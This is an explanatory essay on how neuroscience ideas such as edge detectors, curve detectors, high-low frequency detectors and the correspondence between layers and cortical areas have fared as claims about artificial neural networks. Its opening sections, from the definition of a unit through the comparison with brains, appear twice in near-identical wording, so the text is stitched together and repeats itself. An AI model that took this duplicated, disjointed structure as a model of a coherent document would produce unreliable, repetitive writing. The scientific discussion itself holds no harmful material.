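# How ideas taken from neuroscience have fared as claims about the insides of artificial neural networks

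## What it means to borrow a claim from the brain, and how to test it

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small, connected calculating units. It gets its behaviour mostly from training on examples, not from rules a programmer writes. Such networks recognise images, translate languages and run chatbots. Their name comes from the brain, and their basic unit descends from the idealised nerve cell that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943.

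Nobody designs the inside of a trained network by hand, so researchers have to find words for what they see there, and they have often borrowed them from neuroscience. They have reported edge detectors like those in the visual cortex, single units that seem to represent one person, "grid cells" like the ones that help a rat keep track of its position, and, in 2026, a "global workspace" in a language model. Some of these borrowings led to findings that held up over years of checking, while others led to claims that failed once somebody ran the right control experiment.

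### Units, layers and training

The basic element of a network is the unit. Many papers call it a neuron, but that word is better kept for the brain cell. A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The output is the unit's activation. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) describes this weighted sum followed by a non-linear step as the basic function that units share with real neurons, at least in the abstract.

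Take a unit that reads the brightness of three neighbouring pixels, each between 0 and 1. Its weights are 1, −2 and 1, its bias is −0.5, and its non-linear function turns any negative sum into zero:

activation = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.5)

If the pixels are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, a dark pixel between two bright ones, the sum is 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.8, and the activation is 0.8. If all three pixels are 0.9, the sum is −0.5 and the activation is 0. So this unit shows selectivity for a thin dark line: it responds more to that than to an even patch of light. Units that sit side by side form a layer, and the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next. ("Activation" can also mean the whole list of numbers that a layer puts out.)

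A person could pick those three weights by hand, but in a real network they are set by training. The weights start out random. The training program runs the network on an example, computes a number called the loss that measures how wrong the output was, and works out how the loss would change if each weight rose a little. Then it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This method is called gradient descent. Suppose the right answer for the dark line above was 1 instead of 0.8. With squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves the weights to about 1.04, −1.99 and 1.03 and the bias to −0.46, and the activation rises from 0.80 to 0.90. Training a large language model repeats this kind of step an enormous number of times, with billions of weights.

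Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, points out that a network is completely transparent in one sense, since researchers can read every parameter and activation and know the exact mathematical function. People still feel that they don't understand it. They lack a description shorter than the full list of numbers, and brain theories seem to offer ready-made ones.

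### How a transformer passes information along

Most language models use a design called the transformer, and several of the later analogies depend on how it works. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts the residual stream at that token's position.

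The residual stream is easiest to picture as a running total: at any depth, it is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. The layers come in two kinds. Attention layers move information between token positions, and in a language model they move it only forward from earlier positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain units like the three-pixel one above and work on one position at a time. At the end, a step called unembedding turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores.

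The individual numbers in the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues note that you could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no particular reason to expect the 217th number in the stream to stand for anything, and a theory about single brain cells has no obvious target there. The units of the MLP layers are a better target, because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately. In the stream, researchers look instead for directions, which are patterns across many numbers that may represent a concept.

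The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are units writing to it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, so by Elhage and colleagues' count, the units that write to the stream in the first half of a 50-layer model outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1. This shortage of dimensions is part of the appeal of superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have units by giving them overlapping directions.

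### Three things that get called an analogy

When someone says a network is "like the brain" in some respect, they may be borrowing a description, an account or a method, and each requires different evidence.

A description covers what a network's units respond to, such as edges or faces, while an account covers what the network computes and how. Predictive coding, the theory that each stage of the brain predicts the activity of the stage below and passes on only the errors, is an example of an account. The description can be right while the account built on it is wrong. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023) argue in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* that showing some brain cells are selective for faces doesn't explain how the brain gets from noisy sensory data to "face", or what later processing does with the result.

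Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, think that research on the insides of AI models often stops too early. They use a scheme that David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed in 1976, which separates the questions of what a system does and why, how it does it step by step, and which physical parts carry out the steps. A study that finds a component with a causal effect on the output identifies a part but may not explain any of the steps. Their example is factual recall. Researchers had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but later work found that this didn't establish which layers to change in order to change a fact. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the original studies had assigned the layers a role without spelling out the process that produced the answer.

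Borrowing a method commits a researcher to much less than borrowing a claim. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a long review of what neuroscience could offer AI, matches tools from the two fields: tuning curves with tuning curves, electrical or optical stimulation of brain cells with switching off and editing units, and sparse coding with the sparse autoencoder (a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary). None of these pairings requires the network to work like a brain. Lindsay compares borrowing a method to studying two species with the same technique, which may well show that they solve the same task differently. A borrowed method fails only if it leads researchers to false conclusions about the network.

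### Why a network is easier to check than a brain

In March 2021 Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, a short list of reasons why studying the insides of artificial neural networks is easier than a neuroscientist's job. Olah (2021) says he has no real knowledge of neuroscience, but the comparison has held up well.

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network as it responds to millions of images, without noise, and find the same units unchanged the next day. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites about a million neurons imaged at once in a mouse as a recent high point, and near-complete recording at the level of single cells only in a small worm and the zebrafish. Neuroscientists have also worked for decades towards connectomes, maps of which neurons connect to which, but even a finished map leaves out how strong each connection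 is and whether it excites or inhibits. An artificial network's weights give the connections, their strengths and their signs exactly. You can tell from the weights 1, −2 and 1 that the three-pixel unit responds most strongly to dark lines, before showing it an image.

Image networks also reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, which reduces the number of different units to understand. Olah compares the roughly 150 million neurons of the human primary visual cortex with about 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1, a much-studied image network. That is few enough for a person to go through one by one. Researchers can also build a stimulus from scratch, starting from noise and adjusting the image until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. If a whole dog's head appears, the unit probably isn't just an ear detector. They can switch off units,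 force them to a value or rewrite their connections. And everybody can study the same network, so when one laboratory finds a car detector in InceptionV1, all the others can examine it too.

Together, these make networks a good place to test whether an idea from neuroscience is true of at least one system. Lindsay describes a cycle of applying an analysis, forming a hypothesis about how the system works, and then running the experiment that would show the hypothesis to be wrong. That last experiment is often impossible in a brain but may take an afternoon in a network. Nobody can explain away a failed prediction about a network by pointing to an unrecorded region or a stray chemical signal, because nothing went unrecorded.

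In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, a rough note from October 2021, Olah recalls first thinking the brain analogy was superficial, then coming to accept it because researchers studying networks kept finding things that neuroscientists had already found. These matches are a decent reason to take brain theories seriously as a source of guesses. I don't think they justify more than that on their own, since people who search with a neuroscientist's tools and vocabulary are more likely to find what neuroscientists found.

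## What it means to borrow a claim from the brain, and how to test it

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small, connected calculating units. It gets its behaviour mostly from training on examples rather than from rules that a programmer writes. Such networks recognise images, translate languages and run chatbots. Their name comes from the brain, and their basic unit descends from the idealised nerve cell that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943.

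Nobody designs the inside of a trained network by hand, so researchers have to name what they find there, and they have often borrowed the names from neuroscience. They have reported edge detectors like those in the visual cortex, single elements that seem to stand for one person, "grid cells" like those that help a rat keep track of its position, and, in 2026, a "global workspace" in a language model. Some of these borrowings led to findings that held up through years of checking, while others failed once someone ran the right control experiment.

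### Units, layers and training

The basic element of a network is the unit. Many papers call it a neuron, but that word is better kept for the brain cell. A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The output is the unit's activation. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, describes this weighted sum followed by a non-linear step as the basic function that units share with real neurons, at least in the abstract.

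Take a unit that reads the brightness of three neighbouring pixels, each between 0 and 1. Its weights are 1, −2 and 1, its bias is −0.5, and its non-linear function turns any negative sum into zero:

activation = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.5)

If the pixels are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, a dark pixel between two bright ones, the sum is 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.8, and the activation is 0.8. If all three pixels are 0.9, the sum is −0.5 and the activation is 0. So this unit shows selectivity for a thin dark line: it responds more to that than to an even patch of light. Units that sit side by side form a layer, and the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next. ("Activation" can also mean the whole list of numbers that a layer puts out.)

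A person could pick those three weights by hand, but in a real network training sets them, starting from random values. The training program runs the network on an example, measures the output's error as a number called the loss, and calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose a little. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, a method called gradient descent. Suppose the right answer for the dark line above was 1 instead of 0.8. With squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, one step moves the weights to about 1.04, −1.99 and 1.03 and the bias to −0.46, which raises the activation from 0.80 to 0.90. Training a large language model repeats this kind of step an enormous number of times, over billions of weights.

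Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, points out that a network is completely transparent in one sense, since anyone with access can read every parameter and activation and write down the exact mathematical function. Yet people still feel that they don't understand it. They lack a description shorter than the full list of numbers, and brain theories seem to offer ready-made ones.

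### How a transformer passes information along

Most language models use a design called the transformer, and several of the later analogies depend on how it works. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which is the starting point of the residual stream at that token's position.

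The residual stream can be pictured as a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers move information between token positions, and in a language model they can only bring it forward from earlier ones. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain units like the three-pixel one above and work on one position at a time. A step called unembedding then turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are used to choose the next token.

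The individual numbers in the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the 217th number in the stream to stand for anything, and a theory about single brain cells has no obvious application there. Such a theory applies better to the units of the MLP layers, because the non-linear function acts on each of those separately. In the stream, researchers look for directions, meaning patterns across many numbers that may represent a concept. A model also has far more units than its stream has dimensions, which is part of the appeal of superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have units by giving them overlapping directions.

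### Descriptions, accounts and methods

Someone who compares the inside of a network to the brain may be borrowing a description, an account or a method, and each requires different evidence.

A description covers what a network's units respond to, such as edges or faces, while an account covers what the network computes and how. One example of an account is predictive coding, the theory that each stage of the brain predicts the activity of the stage below and passes on only the errors. The description can be right even when the account built on it is wrong. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023) make this point about the brain in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*: showing that some cells are selective for faces doesn't explain how the brain gets from noisy sensory data to "face", or what later processing does with the result.

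Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, think that research on the insides of AI models often stops too early in just this way. They use a scheme from David Marr and Tomaso Poggio (1976), which distinguishes what a system does and why, the steps by which it does it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. Researchers who find a component with a causal effect on the output have learned something about the parts but perhaps nothing about the steps. Vilas and colleagues give the example of factual recall. Researchers had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but later work found that this didn't imply that editing those layers was the way to edit the fact.

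Borrowing a method commits a researcher to much less than borrowing a claim. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of what neuroscience could offer AI, matches tools from the two fields. For example, it pairs electrical or optical stimulation of brain cells with switching off and editing units, and sparse coding with the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. None of these pairings requires the network to work like a brain. Lindsay compares sharing methods in this way to studying two animal species with one technique, which may well reveal that they solve the same task differently. A borrowed method fails only if it leads people to false conclusions about the network.

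### Why a network is easier to check than a brain

In March 2021 Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who studies the insides of neural networks, published *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, a list of reasons why this work is easier than a neuroscientist's. He disclaims any real knowledge of neuroscience, but neuroscientists have since made much the same comparison.

A researcher can record how every unit in an artificial network responds to millions of images, without noise, and find the same units unchanged the next day. For brains, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites the imaging of about a million mouse neurons at once as a recent high point, and near-complete recording of single cells only in a small worm and the zebrafish. Neuroscientists have also put great effort into connectomes, maps of which neurons connect to which, but Olah notes that even a finished map would leave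 out how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits. A network's weights give all of this exactly. For example, we can tell from the weights 1, −2 and 1 that the three-pixel unit responds to dark lines before showing it an image.

Image networks are also convenient to study because they reuse the same weights at every position in the picture. Olah compares the roughly 150 million neurons of the human primary visual cortex with about 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1, a much-studied image network. A person can go through that many units one by one. Researchers can also build a stimulus by starting from noise and adjusting the image until it strongly activates a chosen unit. If a whole dog's head appears, the unit probably isn't just an ear detector. Researchers can switch units off, force them to a value or rewrite their connections. Everybody can study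 the same network, so a car detector that one laboratory finds in InceptionV1 is there for all the others to examine.

These advantages make networks a good place to test ideas that came from the brain. Lindsay describes a cycle in which researchers apply an analysis, form a hypothesis about how the system works, and then run an experiment that tests it directly. That last experiment is often infeasible in a brain. When a prediction fails in a network, researchers also can't blame an unrecorded region or a stray chemical signal, as they could in a brain, because nothing went unrecorded.

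According to *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Olah once thought the link between artificial neural networks and brains was superficial, but changed his mind because research on networks kept turning up things that neuroscientists had already found. This is a decent reason to look to neuroscience for hypotheses, but weaker evidence that those hypotheses are right, because people who study networks with a neuroscientist's tools and vocabulary are more likely to find what neuroscientists have found.

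AI researchers and neuroscientists also want different things from a network. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, write that interpretability in AI means understanding how a model's components contribute to its output. In neuroscience it means matching those components to brain areas or to known phenomena such as feedback. They conclude that each field can pursue its aim independently of the other. A layer can meet the neuroscience standard without meeting the AI one. It may have a high encoding score, which means a linear map from its activations predicts recorded brain responses well, while nobody knows what the layer does for the network. A claim about a network's insides has to meet the AI standard, whether or not it meets the neuroscience one.

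### Four questions to put to an analogy

One test of a borrowed claim is whether the pattern arose on its own or came from the design or the measure. The three-pixel unit detects dark lines because its weights were chosen in advance, so finding that it does so is not a discovery. The influence of the design is harder to spot in real cases. The convolution and pooling layers of image networks imitate two types of cell in the cat's visual cortex, as Lindsay notes, so some of the resemblance between such a network and a visual cortex was built in. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, raise the same suspicion about grid cells in networks.

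Even when the design is sound, the measure can produce a false finding. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and the standard analyses of the day found brain regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result with a language model that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Using the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple classifier could still tell with non-trivial accuracy whether a review was favourable. The remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the network and see how much of the finding remains.

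Researchers can test a claim about a pattern by changing the pattern and checking whether behaviour changes as claimed. The oldest way to do this is ablation, the counterpart of a lesion, in which they fix a unit's activation at zero or at its average and see what the network can no longer do. If a unit is for recognising faces, ablating it should impair recognition of faces but not of cars. Ablation is imprecise, though, because one activation can carry many facts at once. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching as a more precise method. A researcher runs the model on one input, saves an activation, and pastes it into a run on a second input that differs in a single respect. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a language model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but it answers "Paris" when the researchers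 paste in, at layer 20, the residual stream from the word "Tower" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower.

If pasting an activation into a run that lacked a behaviour restores the behaviour, the activation was sufficient in that run. If pasting in a wrong activation breaks the behaviour, the original activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. When a behaviour needs components A and B together, restoring A alone does nothing. When either component is enough, breaking A alone also has no effect, because B still produces the behaviour. Such backup components are one of several reasons why ablation can mislead.

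A pattern can pass these tests and still be a quirk of one network, so researchers also need to check whether it holds in networks with different random starting weights, designs and training data. Olah calls the recurrence of the same features across models universality, and compares it to bats and dolphins evolving echolocation separately. The need to check many networks is in some tension with the advantage of having researchers study the same one, because what they learn from years of work on InceptionV1 may not apply to other networks.

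The last test is whether the brain theory predicted something that a simpler account would not. Doerig and colleagues borrow this standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged research programmes by whether they keep producing new predictions that come true. Defenders of a theory may adjust it when the facts disagree, as astronomers did when planets strayed from their expected orbits. They kept Newton's laws and supposed that there was another planet, which they could then look for. An analogy that only redescribes what people already knew about a network gives researchers nothing new to look for. The simpler account is often very plain. For example, a network trained on photographs may develop units that respond to edges simply because photographs are full of edges. A theory of the visual cortex deserves credit only if it gets something right that the photographs alone would not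 have led anyone to expect.

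## Edge detectors, curve detectors and the visual hierarchy, 1959 to 2026

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats while showing them projected patterns. Bhalla (2022) recounts in *Face neurons and super-normal stimuli* that they made their main discovery by accident, when some neurons responded best to the straight edge of a slide as it went into the projector. Hubel and Wiesel then varied the angle of the line and found that each of these neurons had a preferred orientation.

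Their 1959 paper mapped the neurons' receptive fields, the regions in which light affects each cell. Typically, light in a long central strip excited the neuron and light on either side inhibited it, or the reverse. This resembles the weights 1, −2 and 1 of the three-pixel unit, stretched into a line. In 1962 they distinguished these "simple cells" from "complex cells", which also prefer one orientation but respond wherever in the receptive field the line falls. They proposed that a complex cell receives input from several simple cells with the same preferred orientation but slightly different positions, and fires when any of them does. Further steps of the same kind could produce cells for corners, then for shapes, and so on up a hierarchy.

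The recordings established what the cells respond to, but the wiring was inferred. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, still describe the earlier evidence for it as mainly correlational. They tested the idea in a mouse with a dataset that combines recordings and electron-microscope images of the connections. Across 706 connected pairs, the receiving neuron tolerated more variation in its preferred image than the sending neuron did, by 0.16 on their index, compared with 0.14 for pairs that ran close together without connecting. The result supports the hierarchy, but by a small margin.

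Engineers had built the idea into networks long before. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima published the neocognitron, which alternates layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells". The S-cells detect a pattern at every position, and a C-cell responds if any nearby S-cell does. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of this general type to read handwritten digits. Convolution and pooling are the modern versions of the two steps. When the three-pixel unit slides along the row 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, its activations are 0, 0.9 and 0, and a pooling unit that takes the largest of them outputs 0.9. If the dark pixel moves one place to the left, the activations become 0.9, 0 and 0, and the pooling unit still outputs 0.9.

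Convolutional networks never copied the visual cortex exactly. Hubel and Wiesel recorded neurons whose receptive fields differed in layout and size, while a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position. Sharing weights this way greatly reduces the number a network needs. The design builds in small receptive fields and a tolerance to shifts that grows from layer to layer, but not a preference for oriented edges, because the weights start out random.

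### Why edges appear

Bruno Olshausen and David Field offered an explanation for the edges in 1996. They asked what set of patterns would let a system describe natural images with few active elements at a time, which is called sparse coding. Their method describes a patch of image I as a weighted sum of patterns φ from a dictionary, and looks for the dictionary and the coefficients a that minimise

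E = Σₚ (Iₚ − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢₚ)² + λ Σᵢ |aᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the pixels p. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. Absolute value is one of several penalties they considered. The program finds the best coefficients for a patch with the dictionary held fixed, then changes the dictionary slightly to lower E, and repeats this over many patches. It also has to control the size of the patterns, because otherwise it could lower the penalty just by enlarging the patterns and shrinking the coefficients.

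A patch of four pixels in a row shows why this favours edges. Suppose the patch is 1, 1, −1, −1, a bright region next to a dark one. A dictionary of single pixels needs four coefficients of size 1, for a penalty of 4λ. A dictionary of the same overall scale that contains the edge pattern ½, ½, −½, −½ needs only one coefficient of 2, for a penalty of 2λ. Both reconstruct the patch perfectly, so the lower penalty favours the edge pattern. For a lone bright pixel, 1, 0, 0, 0, however, the single-pixel dictionary has a penalty of only λ. The other dictionary needs a coefficient of ½ for the edge pattern and for each of its three other striped or flat patterns, for a penalty of 2λ.

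The best dictionary depends on what the images contain. Photographs consist largely of smooth regions with boundaries between them. When Olshausen and Field ran the method on natural scenes, it learned small, oriented, edge-like patterns that closely resembled the receptive fields of simple cells. It learned single pixels when they ran it on artificial images made of scattered single pixels.

Networks trained to recognise objects learn similar filters through a different kind of training. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning dominant in computer vision in 2012, learned many oriented, striped filters in its first layer, along with some blobs of colour. In 2020, *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, described it as widely accepted that image networks learn such "Gabor filters" in their first layer. AlexNet's training used labels and had no explicit sparsity penalty on activations,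 while sparse coding used a penalty and no labels, but both learned from photographs. The filters do resemble cells in the cat's visual cortex, but this is mostly evidence about the structure of images, and gives little reason to think that the network and the cortex learn or compute in the same way.

The function of an edge-selective unit isn't obvious from what it responds to. Bhalla describes a 1988 experiment in which Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained a small network to judge whether a shaded surface was convex or concave. Its middle layer developed orientation-selective units much like Hubel and Wiesel's cells. Someone who had recorded only those units might well have concluded that the network was built to find edges.

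### The case for curve detectors

Researchers agreed much less about the layers after the first. In 2020 many doubted that a network's deeper units detect anything a person could name, and suspected that apparent detectors were responding to textures or other patterns that often appear with objects. Curves were a good test case because they are only slightly more complex than edges and are easy to draw.

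In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied ten units in one layer of InceptionV1, each of which seemed to respond to curves at a particular angle. The network had been trained only to classify photographs, not to detect curves. When the researchers generated images to activate one of these units, they always got a curve, even after adding a term that pushed the images to differ.

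The image that activates a unit most strongly may not be typical of what usually activates it, so the researchers also looked at photographs. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 image crops by hand as curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way or unrelated, without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. Crops with different labels had clearly separate ranges of activation. However, the unit was active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the researchers weighted each level of activation by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

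The other 45% is the weakest part of the evidence. Cammarata and colleagues attribute it to labelling errors and noise, because they found faint curves in many of the supposedly unrelated images after tracing which earlier units had driven the response. That's plausible, but they expected to find curves, which could have influenced how they judged the images.

For a cleaner test, the researchers used simple line drawings, a method borrowed directly from experiments on curve-selective neurons in the brain. The drawings raised the units' activations as much as 24 standard deviations above their average. Color and brightness made little difference, but angle had a large effect. As a curve rotated, one unit's response fell while its neighbor's rose. Corners produced weaker responses than curves, but these grew as the researchers rounded the corners. The responses were also fragile, since barely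 visible changes in a curve could shift an activation by several standard deviations.

A neuroscientist could have run most of these experiments on an animal in some form, but reading the mechanism from the weights has no easy equivalent in animals. Olah and colleagues report that the previous layer contains cruder curve detectors, each connected to a later one by a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the two units prefer a similar angle, the positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. The later unit therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one. Early detectors that face the opposite way have negative weights along the same path. For a later detector tuned to another angle, the whole arrangement is rotated to match. In the next layer, units for circles and spirals use the curve detectors as one would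 expect.

If this explanation is right, researchers should be able to build a curve detector from it. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) did so, with a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. Its units responded to drawn curves approximately as the trained ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. A badly wrong explanation would be unlikely to pass that test. The test doesn't rule out that some other, rare stimulus also activates the trained units, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge.

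They also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and in models trained on photographs of places. In 2020, however, they called their evidence for universality anecdotal. Neuroscience contributed a good guess about what to look for and several methods for checking it. The conclusion doesn't depend on the analogy with the brain, because the weights would implement the same computation even if no animal had a curve-selective neuron.

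Later work has revised the account of the units without overturning the finding. The ten units left gaps at some angles. Gorton (2024, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*) used a sparse autoencoder to find directions across several units that fill some of those gaps. The autoencoder split one unit, which responded to curves at two very different angles, mainly into two directions that each responded to one of the angles and a third that responded to both. The third faded as Gorton made the autoencoder sparser.

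*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats both the units and directions like Gorton's as parts of one continuous representation. Its method lets a single feature occupy several dimensions, and one such feature was active for curves at every angle, with the angle stored as a position around a loop. In the simplest version, the network would store the angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ). A unit with weights cos φ and sin φ would then compute cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ, which equals cos(θ − φ) and peaks when the curve is at angle φ. Ten units with ten values of φ would look like ten separate detectors. On this view, the 2020 description of each unit was accurate, but the continuous representation is the more natural thing to describe.

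### High-low frequency detectors, and a possible match in the mouse

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) describes fifteen units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine texture (high spatial frequency) and the other side is smooth or blurred (low spatial frequency). They respond, for example, to a hummingbird's head feathers against an out-of-focus background, and to a music player's brushed metal next to its shiny screen. Nobody on the team had expected these detectors, so they are less open than curve detectors to the objection that researchers found them because they went looking for them. Neuroscientists already knew of curve-selective neurons when curve detectors were found in artificial networks.

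The mechanism is again visible in the weights. One cluster of earlier units responds to fine texture and another to coarse texture, whatever the orientation. The fine-texture cluster excites each detector on one side of its receptive field and inhibits it on the other, while the coarse-texture cluster does the reverse. The detectors differ mainly in how these two inputs are arranged in space. They mainly help find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 units in the next layer with the strongest connections to them, eight take part in boundary detection. Schubert and colleagues found similar families in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers.

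In March 2020 Olah and colleagues mentioned that some neuroscientists thought these detectors might turn up in brains, and said that a successful prediction of this kind would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Ding and colleagues reported something close to such a success in 2026. They recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice as the mice viewed 5,100 photographs, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. For each neuron, they then generated 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but that the model still predicted would produce a strong response, and showed them to the same mice. On average, the images produced 75% of the response to the neuron's single best image, not far below the 85% the model had predicted.

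Many neurons had a two-part receptive field. One part responded only to a fixed pattern, while the other responded to any crop of a preferred texture. In about three quarters of the neurons tested, the texture part was tuned to the higher spatial frequency. Ding and colleagues say this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors.

The match is partial, because the network's detectors combine two general frequency signals, whereas the mouse neurons respond best to a specific pattern on the low-frequency side. The researchers also ran the most direct test of frequency boundaries only on the model of the mouse neurons. They replaced objects and backgrounds with gratings, and 99.1% of the modelled neurons responded most strongly to an image with a boundary. The best boundary was a difference in frequency alone for 39.2%, in orientation alone for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Still, the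 two-part structure held up in the living animals, which makes this one of the better cases of a network feature with a counterpart in the brain. The shared cause may again be that photographs, and the world they show, often have a sharp object in front of a blurred background.

### Do layers correspond to cortical areas?

A much broader claim is that whole layers of an image network correspond to stages of the primate visual system. The stages run from V1, the primary visual cortex, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, where many neurons respond to complex objects. The usual evidence is the encoding score.

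To score how well a layer predicts activity in a brain area, researchers show the same images to an animal and to a network. For each image, they record the layer's activations x and one neuron's response y. Using most of the images, they fit weights w so that w·x comes close to y, usually with some limit on the weights because a layer may have more units than there are images. They then predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images and correlate these predictions with the recordings. Even a perfect model can't reach a correlation of 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the same image is shown. The researchers therefore divide by an estimate of the best possible correlation, called the noise ceiling. If the raw correlation is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.8, the score is 0.75, which corresponds to about 56% of the variance that a model could explain. The layer's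 score for the brain area is the median over many neurons.

Daniel Yamins and colleagues made the influential case for the correspondence in 2014. They optimised networks to recognise objects, without using any brain data, and then fitted linear maps from the networks to recordings from monkeys. The top layer of their best network explained just under half of the explainable variance in IT, more than earlier models had, while an intermediate layer predicted V4 better. Across many candidate networks, those that recognised objects better also tended to predict IT better. In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues turned such comparisons into Brain-Score, a public benchmark that combines encoding scores for several brain areas with a comparison of errors in object recognition. Networks that recognised objects better generally had higher Brain-Scores, but the relationship weakened among the most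 accurate networks.

These results are impressive, since nothing in the training forced an intermediate layer to predict V4. But much of the predictive success comes from the linear map, which can pick out and reweight whatever in the layer correlates with the neuron's response and ignore everything else. Suppose a neuron responds to the shape of wings and a unit responds to blue backgrounds. In ordinary photographs of aeroplanes, their responses rise and fall together, so the unit helps to predict the neuron although it detects something else. Results for early vision also call for caution, because Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues found in 2021 that trained networks did only slightly better there than an untrained one.

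In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people and networks classify images by shape or by texture. They used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image network, chose it 22% of the time, and GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1, about 31%. So a network can contain well-documented curve detectors and still classify mainly by texture, which means that finding a unit doesn't show how much the output depends on it.

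In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues used results like this to make a general critique. They argued that benchmarks such as Brain-Score reward prediction on collections of images in which many features vary together, so a high score may come from the wrong features. Psychologists instead test hypotheses about mechanism by changing one thing at a time, and in such experiments the networks often behaved quite unlike people. For example, they relied on texture and were poor at using the relations between an object's parts.

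The journal published the critique with a large set of replies. James DiCarlo and colleagues, among them Yamins and Schrimpf, answered that the field needs models that take actual images as input and a common way to score those models, and that the scoring should include psychological findings. Tal Golan and colleagues replied that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of some networks doesn't refute the approach. Doerig and colleagues defend the approach on similar grounds, arguing that a prediction may fail because an auxiliary assumption is wrong.

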